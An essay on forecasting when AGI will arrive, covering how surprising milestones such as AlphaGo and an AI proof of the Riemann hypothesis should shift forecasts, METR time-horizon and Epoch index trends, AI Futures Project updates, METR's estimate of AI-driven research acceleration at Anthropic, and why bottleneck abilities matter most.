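In January 2016, Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. The win came about eighty years ahead of Hut's figure and, more tellingly, five to ten years before the president of the British Go Association had expected it. AlphaGo had learned to judge positions by studying experts' games and then playing against itself, so it needed far less searching. Go was much less hard for deep neural networks (programs loosely modelled on the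 brain that learn from examples) than for the methods people knew in 1997.

Go therefore fits the difficulty view less well than chess does. AlphaGo could no more discuss poetry than Deep Blue could, but a new general method makes many tasks easier at once, including tasks nobody has tried it on yet. This is one of the main reasons the difficulty of one task is correlated with that of another. Deep neural networks that improve through practice later became the basis of today's language models. A forecaster in 2016 should have asked less about Go and more about what else the method could learn.

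### The monkey in the tree

The press committed what is called the "first-step fallacy" when it hailed Deep Blue as a first step towards something bigger. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) traces the term to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, from whom the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus borrowed it. The fallacy is to suppose that all work in AI lies on one continuous line ending in true AI, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress towards it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

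The monkey is higher up than it was, but we can't learn anything about rockets from its height. Likewise, Dreyfus thought that AI would eventually run into an obstacle that the early successes hadn't touched, and that this obstacle had always been common sense. If he was right, AGI's difficulty in the model would consist mostly of something the milestone doesn't measure, and the correlation would be close to zero.

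Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, cites three examples of products that people had announced as first steps: Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, and GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Five years on, the three look very different. Watson did well in demonstrations and poorly in real-world use. GPT-3 was a step in the very sense that Dreyfus thought was an illusion, because OpenAI and its rivals extended the same approach to build models that hold conversations, write software and prove theorems.

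At least one person reasoned that way early on and got it right. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls a 2019 blog post by Scott Alexander about GPT-2, which couldn't count past five without mistakes. Alexander guessed that a very similar program with a thousand times more data and computing power would be able to do sums with large numbers. He then extended this reasoning as far as P versus NP, one of the great open problems of mathematics. The same reasoning applied to Deep Blue would have been a clear example of the first-step fallacy.

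The fallacy is a fair warning, but it doesn't always apply. Unlike Deep Blue, GPT-2 had picked up several small skills that nobody had set out to teach it, such as counting to five and making acronyms. When a system can do things outside the task that made it famous, we have some evidence that the difficulties of different tasks are linked, at least for systems of that kind.

Some of Mitchell's other examples are also out of date. In 2021 she listed conversation among the things that people do without much thought but machines find hardest. Chatbots now do it routinely. She opened with the self-driving cars that companies had promised for 2020 and failed to deliver, and these are now on the roads. She also mentioned housekeeping robots, which most homes still don't have. She was right that mathematics is relatively easy for machines.

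Her question about Go has lasted best. DeepMind's researchers had described the game as one of "the most challenging of domains", and she asked for whom it was challenging. The psychologist Gary Marcus had pointed out that charades, which children play, was much harder for AI than Go. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects us to remember the proof as the moment AI overtook people in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". That may well be true, but it is a ranking of difficulty for humans, and a forecaster needs a further reason to use it to date AGI.

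### Moravec's paradox

What is hard for people is a poor guide to what is hard for AI, so the Riemann proof need not mean that nearly everything else is within reach. The best-known argument for this comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 he wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. He argued that evolution has been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so we do these things very well without noticing. Abstract thought is less than 100,000 years old by his reckoning, and it feels difficult because we are still bad at it.

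Someone who accepts Moravec's paradox would expect AI to prove great theorems before it can fold laundry, so they wouldn't take such a proof as a sign that AI would soon be able to fold laundry.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested the claim. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, and the tasks AI researchers talk about are not a fair sample. They ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, because those are boring. They also tend to avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, because they make no progress on them.

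An example with 100 imaginary tasks shows this effect. Suppose 25 are easy for both people and AI, 25 are hard for both, 25 are easy only for people, and 25 are easy only for AI. Across all 100, the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. If we drop the first two groups because nobody finds them interesting, every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa. This perfect inverse relationship comes entirely from the choice of tasks. Anyone who uses famous examples to estimate how closely two kinds of difficulty are linked will have the same problem.

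Narayanan's counterexample to Moravec's paradox is computer vision, which researchers cited as proof of the paradox until deep learning made object recognition far better in about 2012. The main ideas behind deep learning predate Moravec's book. He thinks people who feel safe from sudden progress in robotics because robotics is "hard" are taking false comfort.

He would rather ask whether a task belongs to a closed world, with fixed rules and quick, accurate feedback, or an open one. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once which it won, but no AI can write millions of legal arguments and quickly learn which were good. In the same essay he called superhuman AI reasoning a myth, which proved wrong in mathematics by the end of the year. His distinction held up better, since mathematics also offers quick, accurate feedback when a computer can check a formal proof line by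 line. But research mathematics is a far bigger world than chess, so quick feedback seems to take AI further than he expected.

This year's evidence also fits Moravec's ordering, whatever the reason for it. Snider (2026) observes in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that superhuman research arrived before AI that can act on its own across the real world, even though the companies were training their models for both.

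### "Easier than expected"

The Riemann proof came about nine years before the date that Metaculus forecasters had been giving only days earlier. Someone on the social network X suggested that if AI solved the problem sooner than we expected, perhaps the problem was easier than we expected. Häggström, a mathematician who fears that AI will soon escape human control, calls this mostly "cope", a way of avoiding an unwelcome conclusion. He also reports a reply from Nate Soares, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Soares granted the point but said that if even the Riemann hypothesis can turn out to be easier than people thought, perhaps we should worry that the same will be true of "finding radically more efficient AI algos".

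Häggström's word seems too harsh. With the standard deviations we used earlier, the person on X is right about nearly eight of the nine years. But he gave no reason to think the lesson applies only to this theorem, and Soares's reply addresses that omission. Soares grants that the theorem's difficulty explains the whole surprise, rather than arguing that AI is progressing faster than we thought. He then claims, in effect, that the theorem's difficulty is correlated with the difficulty of improving AI. His reply has no force if that correlation is zero. But if it is 0.8, and our forecaster is as unsure about the difficulty of improving AI as about the theorem's, she should expect the better algorithms about seven years sooner.

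One way to tell whether an early milestone reflects fast progress or an easy problem is to list the reasons the theorem might have been easier for AI than for people, and check whether each would also help AI find better algorithms.

- **Feedback.** A computer can tell an AI system whether its proof is valid. A computer can also measure whether a new training method works, although each trial costs time and computing power.
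- **Breadth.** Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who worked on the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, was struck by how much mathematics it drew on, as Mowshowitz relates. Wide reading should help in AI research too, though perhaps less if the useful ideas turn out to be simple ones.
- **Stamina.** The written explanation of the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages. That would be a great advantage in a long engineering project. It would be less of one in guessing which of many short programs is worth trying.
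- **Something to find.** Most mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis was true and hoped that somebody would eventually prove it. Nobody knows whether radically more efficient algorithms exist, and no amount of skill can find them if they don't.

Feedback counts strongly for Soares, breadth and stamina count for him in part, and the last item counts against him.

In 2015 and 2016, newspapers predicted self-driving cars by 2020, and Go experts thought a champion program was five or ten years off. A program reached champion level at Go almost at once, while self-driving cars came late, although both used deep learning. Anyone who had inferred from Go that driving would also be easier than expected would have been badly wrong. But AI research is much more like mathematics than driving is. Häggström argues that skill at mathematics, software engineering or cybersecurity has much in common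 with skill at AI research, and that AI has made great advances in all three in the past year.

We would expect three related fields to advance together if their difficulties were correlated, but equally if AI as a whole had sped up, and we can't tell which happened from these fields alone. The difference hardly matters for a forecast of AI research, because the date comes forward either way. It matters a great deal for a task like assembling a model car, which we should expect sooner only if the cause was faster progress overall rather than a run of easy theorems.

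Soares's claim is also about algorithms, so a forecast of AGI has to account for how much AGI depends on them. Suppose our forecaster puts the correlation between the theorem's difficulty and that of better algorithms at 0.5, which seems defensible on this evidence. If she thinks AGI depends mainly on better algorithms, she might put the correlation between algorithms and AGI at 0.8. If algorithms are the only connection between the theorem and AGI, she can multiply the two correlations to get 0.4, and a nine-year surprise then brings her AGI date forward by 4.3 years. If her definition of AGI also requires a capable robot, she might lower the second correlation to 0.5. The combined correlation is then 0.25, and her date comes forward by 3.1 years.

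## Why do many forecasters rely on aggregate trends instead?

Our forecaster can learn little about the pace of AI from one early theorem, because she probably misjudged the theorem more than the pace. She can learn more from several milestones. Suppose she picks ten that have as little in common as possible, such as a theorem, a warehouse robot and a translated novel, and writes down the year she expects each one. Once all ten have happened, a few have come late and others very early, but on average they have come nine years early.

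In the model from the last section, her uncertainty has a standard deviation of 3 years for the pace and 8 years for each difficulty. The pace moves all ten dates together, so averaging leaves that part alone. If the difficulties are unrelated, her errors about them partly cancel, and their variance shrinks by a factor of ten:

Var(average of ten) = 3² + 8²/10 = 9 + 6.4 = 15.4

The covariance with her AGI date is still 9, so that date comes forward by 9/15.4 × 9, or 5.3 years. A single theorem that came just as early moved it by 1.1 years.

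| Milestones averaged | Chance that the average is nine or more years early | An average nine years early moves her AGI date by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1.1 years |
| 3 | 5% | 2.7 years |
| 10 | 1% | 5.3 years |
| 100 | 0.2% | 8.4 years |

The main argument for aggregate trends is that an average of many results rarely differs much from what a forecaster expected, and when it does, the most likely reason is that she misjudged the pace of AI progress.

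Averaging across milestones only works if the forecaster counts the late ones too. If she has predicted dates for ten milestones and checks when six have happened, she is averaging the six earliest, and AI will look ahead of schedule even if it isn't. Pooled benchmarks avoid this problem because every new model attempts the whole test, and the score includes its failures.

### When the errors don't cancel

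Ten similar milestones are much weaker evidence than ten dissimilar ones. Suppose our forecaster picks ten tasks in programming and mathematics, and her errors about their difficulty have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average is now 9 + 64 × (0.3 + 0.7/10), or 32.7. If AGI's difficulty has nothing to do with these tasks, a nine-year surprise moves her AGI date by only 2.5 years. Even with a million tasks of the same kind, the shift would be only 2.9 years.

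But AGI may well share whatever made the ten tasks easier. If AGI's difficulty also has a correlation of 0.3 with the difficulty of each task, the same surprise moves her AGI date by 7.8 years. So she needs to know what the tasks in an average have in common and whether AGI shares it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2, for which there was less data. The three aren't independent pieces of evidence, because they were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies have trained their models hardest. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

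### How METR measures the time horizon

The best-known trend in AI forecasting is METR's time horizon, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). To calculate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs each AI model on the same tasks, and plots the model's success rate against how long the tasks take a person. In early 2025, the best models almost always completed tasks that take people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours.

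METR then fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's results. We can write it like this, where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^b)

When the task length equals the time horizon, the model's chance of success is exactly 50%. If a model has a five-hour horizon and b is 1, it has an 83% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a twenty-hour task, according to the curve. Its horizon at an 80% success rate would be 75 minutes, so people who quote a time horizon should always give the success rate.

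The seven-month doubling time was a long-run average. Greenblatt put it at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the series with a new set of tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update found that the best models have a time horizon of about a working week, and that it doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year.

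### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compares models across different benchmarks. Models soon score close to 100% on old benchmarks, so new ones replace them, and few models have taken all the same tests. Epoch AI therefore uses all the scores together to estimate a capability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark. A model's expected score is again a logistic function of the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. If a model scores well on a benchmark where most others score poorly, its estimated capability goes up. If weak models also do well on that benchmark, its estimated difficulty goes down.

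Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 160, and each point of capability multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.1. A model at 150 would score about 27% and a model at 170 about 73%. Forecasters can still place a third model on the same scale without a score on this benchmark, if it took other benchmarks that these two models also took.

Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 points on its index in November 2026. In September, it had estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. Unlike METR's hours, the points have no meaning outside the index, but the index covers many more kinds of task.

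### What one new score should do to the line

In mid-August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the best ECI score at 161, rising by 15 points a year. At that rate, the best model in early November would have scored between 164 and 165. Fable 5.2 scored 174, which the trend would not have reached until the following June.

A trend-follower would not conclude from this that AI is now seven or eight months ahead. Single models scatter around any line, because companies release them at irregular intervals and occasionally train one that is unusually large. Say the scatter has a standard deviation of 4 points, and our forecaster is unsure of the line's true height by 2 points. She should then raise the line by this share of the gap:

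2² / (2² + 4²) = 1/5

That is 1.9 points, or about six weeks of progress. If another company's model scores the same, the scatter partly cancels, and the share rises to a third and the total to about two and a half months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 about a week later. This is the same calculation as for the ten milestones, with the scatter of single models in place of the difficulty of single tasks.

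A forecaster who follows a trend also has to decide whether the trend line has shifted upwards or become steeper. If scores have permanently jumped by ten points and then keep rising by 15 points a year, every future date comes eight months sooner. If the slope has doubled, every wait is halved, so the distant dates move furthest. She can't tell which has happened from one score, and even two or three are weak evidence, so a careful forecaster changes her estimate slowly at first and then quite fast.

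### Where does the line have to stop?

Knowing the line isn't enough to date AGI, because she also needs to know which point on it corresponds to AGI. Nobody has an agreed answer. Starting from a 40-hour time horizon in late November 2026, these are the dates a straight extrapolation gives for three possible requirements, at METR's current doubling time and at the older one of seven months:

| Time horizon required | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
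|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | July 2029 | February 2032 |

In the middle column, the dates for the shortest and longest requirements are only two years apart, even though the longest is 120 times the shortest. This gives some support to forecasters who rely on trends, because when a quantity grows this fast, even a large mistake about the endpoint changes the forecast date only slightly. But the table gives no date for someone who thinks no time horizon on software tasks is long enough, because AGI also needs abilities those tasks don't test.

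People also disagree about the shape of the curve. A ten-year horizon is nine doublings away, which would take 32 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the nine doublings take 22 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. If each takes 10% longer, they take 49 months. It's hard to tell these cases apart with only a few years of noisy scores. Some people think it's natural for the curve to bend upwards, since an AI that can keep a project going for a year may need few new skills to keep it going for ten. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis that found a doubling time of about 3.5 months in recent models, included a scenario in which growth slowed to the old seven-month pace by the end of 2026, but that slowdown hasn't happened so far.

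Part of the disagreement comes from how AI capability is measured. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that one more point on an AI benchmark may be a trivial gain or an enormous one, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer. Saying that AI is "improving exponentially" means little without a scale with equal steps.

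In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) analyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that multiplying human time by a given factor always makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that between about two and thirty minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one with much less improvement than it needed to go from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Human working time is a measure of how hard tasks are for people, and averaging over many tasks doesn't make it a measure of how hard they are for AI.

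### Work that nobody can mark automatically

The time horizon is based mostly on software tasks with checkable answers. For the November update, METR added some tasks that require judgment, and the results were much weaker. Faisal reports that METR's researchers asked models to design tests of AI for METR's own work, and none of the designs was good enough. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are too few of these tasks to estimate a growth rate. METR also had to estimate most of the human completion times in the new set, because very few people will spend weeks on a task just to be timed.

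Epoch AI found something similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The investor Ramez Naam estimated the gap using internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. He calculated that, at an 80% success rate, Google's models had a time horizon of about nine minutes on real work and OpenAI's about sixteen. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher.

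How much this gap matters for a forecast depends on whether it is growing. If the time horizon for real work always lags by a factor of 40, it is a little over five doublings behind. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would reach today's headline figure in about a year and a half, which is a modest delay. If real-world horizons are also doubling more slowly, the delay grows every year, and a forecaster who extrapolates from the software tasks will be too early by that growing amount.

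### Breaks in the trend

Forecasters can't tell from a trend line alone when its slope is about to change. nostalgebraist, a blogger who writes about language models, argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running thread begun in 2024) that the slope of the best ECI scores roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024. That was when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If the slope went from 7 points a year to 14, a forecast that extended the old trend from just before the change would have been 14 points too low two years later, equal to a year of progress at the new pace.

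Averaging cancels errors about single tasks, but not an error about the pace of progress, which affects every task. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments build monitoring that can detect sudden breaks in trends as well as extrapolate existing ones. They also note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, so evidence of a break has to come from new tests.

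### April and August 2026

The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. It publishes its forecasts several times a year with the model behind them, so readers can see why each forecast changed.

In April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was that three newly measured models had continued the trend of fast growth in time horizons, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But roughly a third of his move, about six months, came from his impression of a single model, Opus 4.6, which led him to lower the requirement for an Automated Coder.

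By August, Lifland and colleagues had grown uneasy about resting so much on the time horizon. They added two other ways to place the endpoint. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The other, which they trust most, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's best guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and a requirement of 20 for the Automated Coder. The quantity that doubles therefore had to grow from 1 to 19:

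log₂ 19 × 5 months = 4.2 × 5 months = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The full model allows for AI speeding up its own development and comes out earlier.

The group said its timelines had shortened slightly. Kokotajlo's median was now November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. The upper ends of their forecasts were much further apart. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, and Lifland by October 2070.

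Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizon, uplift and revenue, had produced nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. Three methods are more reliable than one if their errors are unrelated, but the same person had guessed the inputs to all three, and each method assumed much the same rate of underlying progress. If that rate was too slow, all three would give dates that were too late. The forecasters admitted they might have been subconsciously drawn to inputs that confirmed their existing views.

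### METR's estimate in November

From August 12 to October 29, a METR team worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and hiring. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, estimated a doubling of progress on well-specified tasks compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

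The published evidence is an aggregate trend. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, which also covers its unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 these scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR attached a long list of caveats:

- The researchers wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.
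- Reasonable changes to the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models brought the estimate down to 1.4. METR couldn't tell whether that was because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.
- They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but were very unsure of that share. Other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025.
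- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the team found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations anyway.

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. He still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

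Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and took no part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling implies a much larger speed-up in the researchers' work. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power is growing no faster than before, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast for the total to double, perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so speeding up the researchers alone has a limited effect. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, she squares the figure for algorithms, which gives a speed-up of four to nine times in the researchers' work. She raises this to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner when people work faster. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated about twelve.

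Cotra called the report the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years, much bigger than a recent attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A trend-follower would probably rank them in the same order, because the attack was a single event while the report was about the overall pace of AI progress.

### Keeping only the futures that fit

Lifland and colleagues responded within five days. They started from METR's figure of 1.9 and its guess that AI accounted for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, which put AI's own contribution at 1.7. Their most aggressive model had given that figure a chance of under 4%. That amounts to over 4.6 bits of surprise, more than our forecaster felt when ten shops with no human managers made a profit.

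Their model draws a value for each uncertain input, such as how quickly AI's judgment about research improves, simulates the future that follows, and repeats this many times. To account for METR's report, they discarded every simulated future in which AI's contribution in November 2026 didn't match the estimate, without changing the probabilities used to draw the inputs. The remaining futures made up their new forecast.

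This method applies Bayes' rule by counting. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated futures, and in 200 of them AI can replace a company's human researchers by the end of 2027. If 32 of those 200 match METR's estimate but only 3 of the other 800 do, 35 futures remain. The probability that AI can replace the researchers by the end of 2027 rises from 20% to 32/35, or 91%. Nobody has to state a likelihood ratio, but it can be calculated from the counts. METR's estimate matched 16% of the futures with early arrival and about 0.4% of the rest, a ratio of about 43.

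The forecast was for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. The median date among the surviving futures was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 moved the dates later, because AI's contribution had been growing faster than that in most of the surviving futures.

This method calls for caution because the surviving futures all come from the edge of the model, where the inputs took unusual values. A model whose prediction has just been badly wrong is least reliable there. The paper investigates what went wrong with its own model but reaches no firm conclusion.

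The other problem is that a filter set at 1.7 treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose a forecaster had expected a speed-up of about 1.2 and put a 4% chance on 1.7 or more. If METR's figure could easily be off by a quarter in either direction, her new estimate should fall between the two. Weighting each by its precision on a logarithmic scale gives about 1.4. That would still bring her dates forward, but by much less than the filter does.

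Besides using the filter, the authors made several simpler extrapolations, some of which assumed no further acceleration. Most of these gave dates in the second half of 2027. The latest date, mid-2028, came from an extrapolation based on how much faster Anthropic's staff said they were working. The authors' shared forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 drew on all of these methods and assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. For AI better than top experts at virtually everything, they gave chances of between 35% and 65% before 2028.

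### Did the trend really bend?

nostalgebraist reads the same graph differently, agreeing that the pace of Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in late 2025 but thinking that the company was late to a speed-up OpenAI had already had. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, since AI agents weren't good enough then. If Anthropic's speed-up had the same cause, its models will now improve along a steeper but straight line, whereas on the AI Futures Project's reading the line will keep getting steeper.

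dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and suggested a compromise. One large jump when Anthropic introduced its bigger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits the points quite well. A forecaster who accepts this should bring her date forward once for the jump and again, by a smaller amount than METR's figure suggests, for the slope.

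The choice between these explanations depends on a handful of recent models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support a single jump with no change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Because the companies hold back their strongest models, outsiders who follow the public trend may not see a break until several months after it happens.

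Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his forecast. People inside the companies had been saying for months that progress was speeding up, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Opus 5.5, but Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz wrote that anyone who needed a large update had made a mistake beforehand. That is a little hard on people who reasonably doubted what companies say about their own products, but it explains why one report moved some forecasters' estimates by more than a year and others' hardly at all.

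The AI Futures Project had already moved its forecast to 2027, because of a change in a growth rate, before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis later in November. Faster progress makes every hard problem likely to be solved sooner, so a forecaster who had adopted the new trend already had reason to think such a proof more likely. She could not then count the whole of the proof as new evidence of faster progress.

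## Which results bear most on when AGI arrives?

A system that lacks any one of the abilities AGI requires isn't AGI, however good it is at everything else. AGI therefore arrives only when the last of these abilities does. A result about an ability that was going to come early anyway hardly changes that date, even if the result is very surprising.

### Waiting for the last ability

Say our forecaster thinks AI lacks only two of the abilities that AGI needs. Ability M is research-level mathematics, which she expects in either 2028 or 2036. Ability W is handling a messy workplace project from start to finish, which she expects in either 2032 or 2040. She thinks each ability's two dates are equally likely and that neither ability affects the other, so each row of this table has a 25% chance:

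| M arrives | W arrives | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2032 | 2032 |
| 2028 | 2040 | 2040 |
| 2036 | 2032 | 2036 |
| 2036 | 2040 | 2040 |

Her expected date for AGI is 2037, the average of the last column. If AI masters M in 2028, four years before her average date for it, only the first two rows are still possible. Their AGI dates average 2036, so the four-year surprise moves her expected date for AGI one year earlier.

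The shift is small because M's date only matters if W comes in 2032. If W comes in 2040, AGI can't arrive before then, whatever happens in mathematics. News about W would move her forecast more. If she learned instead that W will come in 2032, also four years before its average, her AGI date would move to 2034. In this example the shift equals the surprise multiplied by the chance that the ability is the last to arrive, which is a quarter for M and three-quarters for W. If AGI needed ten missing abilities, most of them would have only a small chance of being last.

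This is a real worry because AI's abilities are very uneven. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

But this argument has limits. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, acknowledges that AI's superhuman strengths might make up for one or two weaknesses. An AI system that can't remember last week's work might manage by keeping excellent notes, and one with poor judgment might try a thousand approaches and keep the best. A forecaster who is sure W is indispensable should ask whether a system that was extremely good at M could compensate for lacking W.

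### When one ability speeds up another

The one-year answer also assumes that the difficulties of M and W are unrelated and that reaching M does not bring W closer. If the difficulties are correlated, an early M makes an early W more likely. AI that does mathematics might not help much with workplace projects, but AI that does AI research could help with almost everything AGI still needs.

Suppose M is now AI research, with the same dates as before, and that once it arrives, all the remaining work on W goes faster:

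| Work on W once M arrives | Expected AGI date beforehand | After M arrives in 2028 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faster | 2037 | 2036 | 1 year |
| Twice as fast | mid-2034 | 2032 | 2.5 years |
| Three times as fast | September 2033 | September 2030 | 3 years |

With an unlimited speed-up, the shift would reach the full four years, because AGI would arrive as soon as M did. The shift is even larger for a forecaster who hadn't allowed for any speed-up. If she expected AGI in 2037, and learns in 2028 that M has arrived and doubles the pace of work on W, her forecast moves five years earlier, to 2032. One of those years comes from M's early arrival and four come from learning that M speeds up the work.

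The size of the speed-up depends partly on how much of the work AI can do. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if AI does a share p of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes 1/(1 − p) times as fast. AI that does half of the work instantly only doubles the pace, and AI that does 90% makes it ten times as fast. The essay on indicators gives this as a reason why AI might do no more than double the speed of AI researchers for years.

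Ho and Whitfill ask how much faster AI would progress if a million AI systems, each better than the best human researcher, all worked on it. They argue that the debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains AI models. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. But AI helps most on tasks like this one, which have a clear number to improve. Amdahl's law is a reason to expect a smaller gain across a whole research project, since any steps that AI doesn't speed up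 take as long as before. METR separately estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, which suggests that AI is already speeding up some of the work on its own successors.

### What makes a result informative?

The example shows why our forecaster should care most about likely bottlenecks, the abilities that have a good chance of arriving last. She can find candidates by asking what AI would still lack if every current trend continued for three years.

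A forecaster should also ask whether the method behind a result is general. A training method that works on many tasks may bring several missing abilities closer, including the bottleneck, while a system built for one task does not advance the others.

A result also has to show the ability it appears to show. If the answers leaked into a model's training data, or if the system tried a million possibilities on a problem where that isn't practical in general, then the milestone hasn't been reached. But brute force can still count if it is cheap and works on the real task, because an employer won't care how the system did it.

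Finally, forecasters who expect AGI at different times should have disagreed about the result beforehand. Otherwise its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Deep Blue scores poorly on these criteria because it was narrow and relied on brute force, while AlphaGo scores better on both counts. These judgments are sensible, but anyone who draws up criteria today already knows what those systems led to, so recent results are a fairer test.

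OpenAI's 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. The score is remarkable but does poorly on the last criterion. The 2025 essay described a slow path, on which AI has had no "Earth-shaking impact" by 2035, and a fast one. Models get increasingly impressive results on FrontierMath even on the slow path. The author expected the paths to differ on whether the same skill would extend to work without black-and-white answers, so a forecaster choosing between them should look at results on that kind of work.

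### Failures and missing milestones

In the original example, where M doesn't affect W, our forecaster learns nothing from the lack of W in 2030, because she never expected it before 2032. If 2032 passes without W, she knows it will come in 2040. If M arrived in 2028, this moves her AGI forecast four years later, from 2036 to 2040. That is four times as far as the breakthrough in mathematics moved it, even though nobody announces that an ability has failed to appear.

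A missing milestone should therefore change a forecast only if it was expected by now, and should change it most if it concerns the bottleneck. Real forecasts use ranges of dates rather than two fixed ones, so she would normally move her AGI forecast a little later with each year that passes without W.

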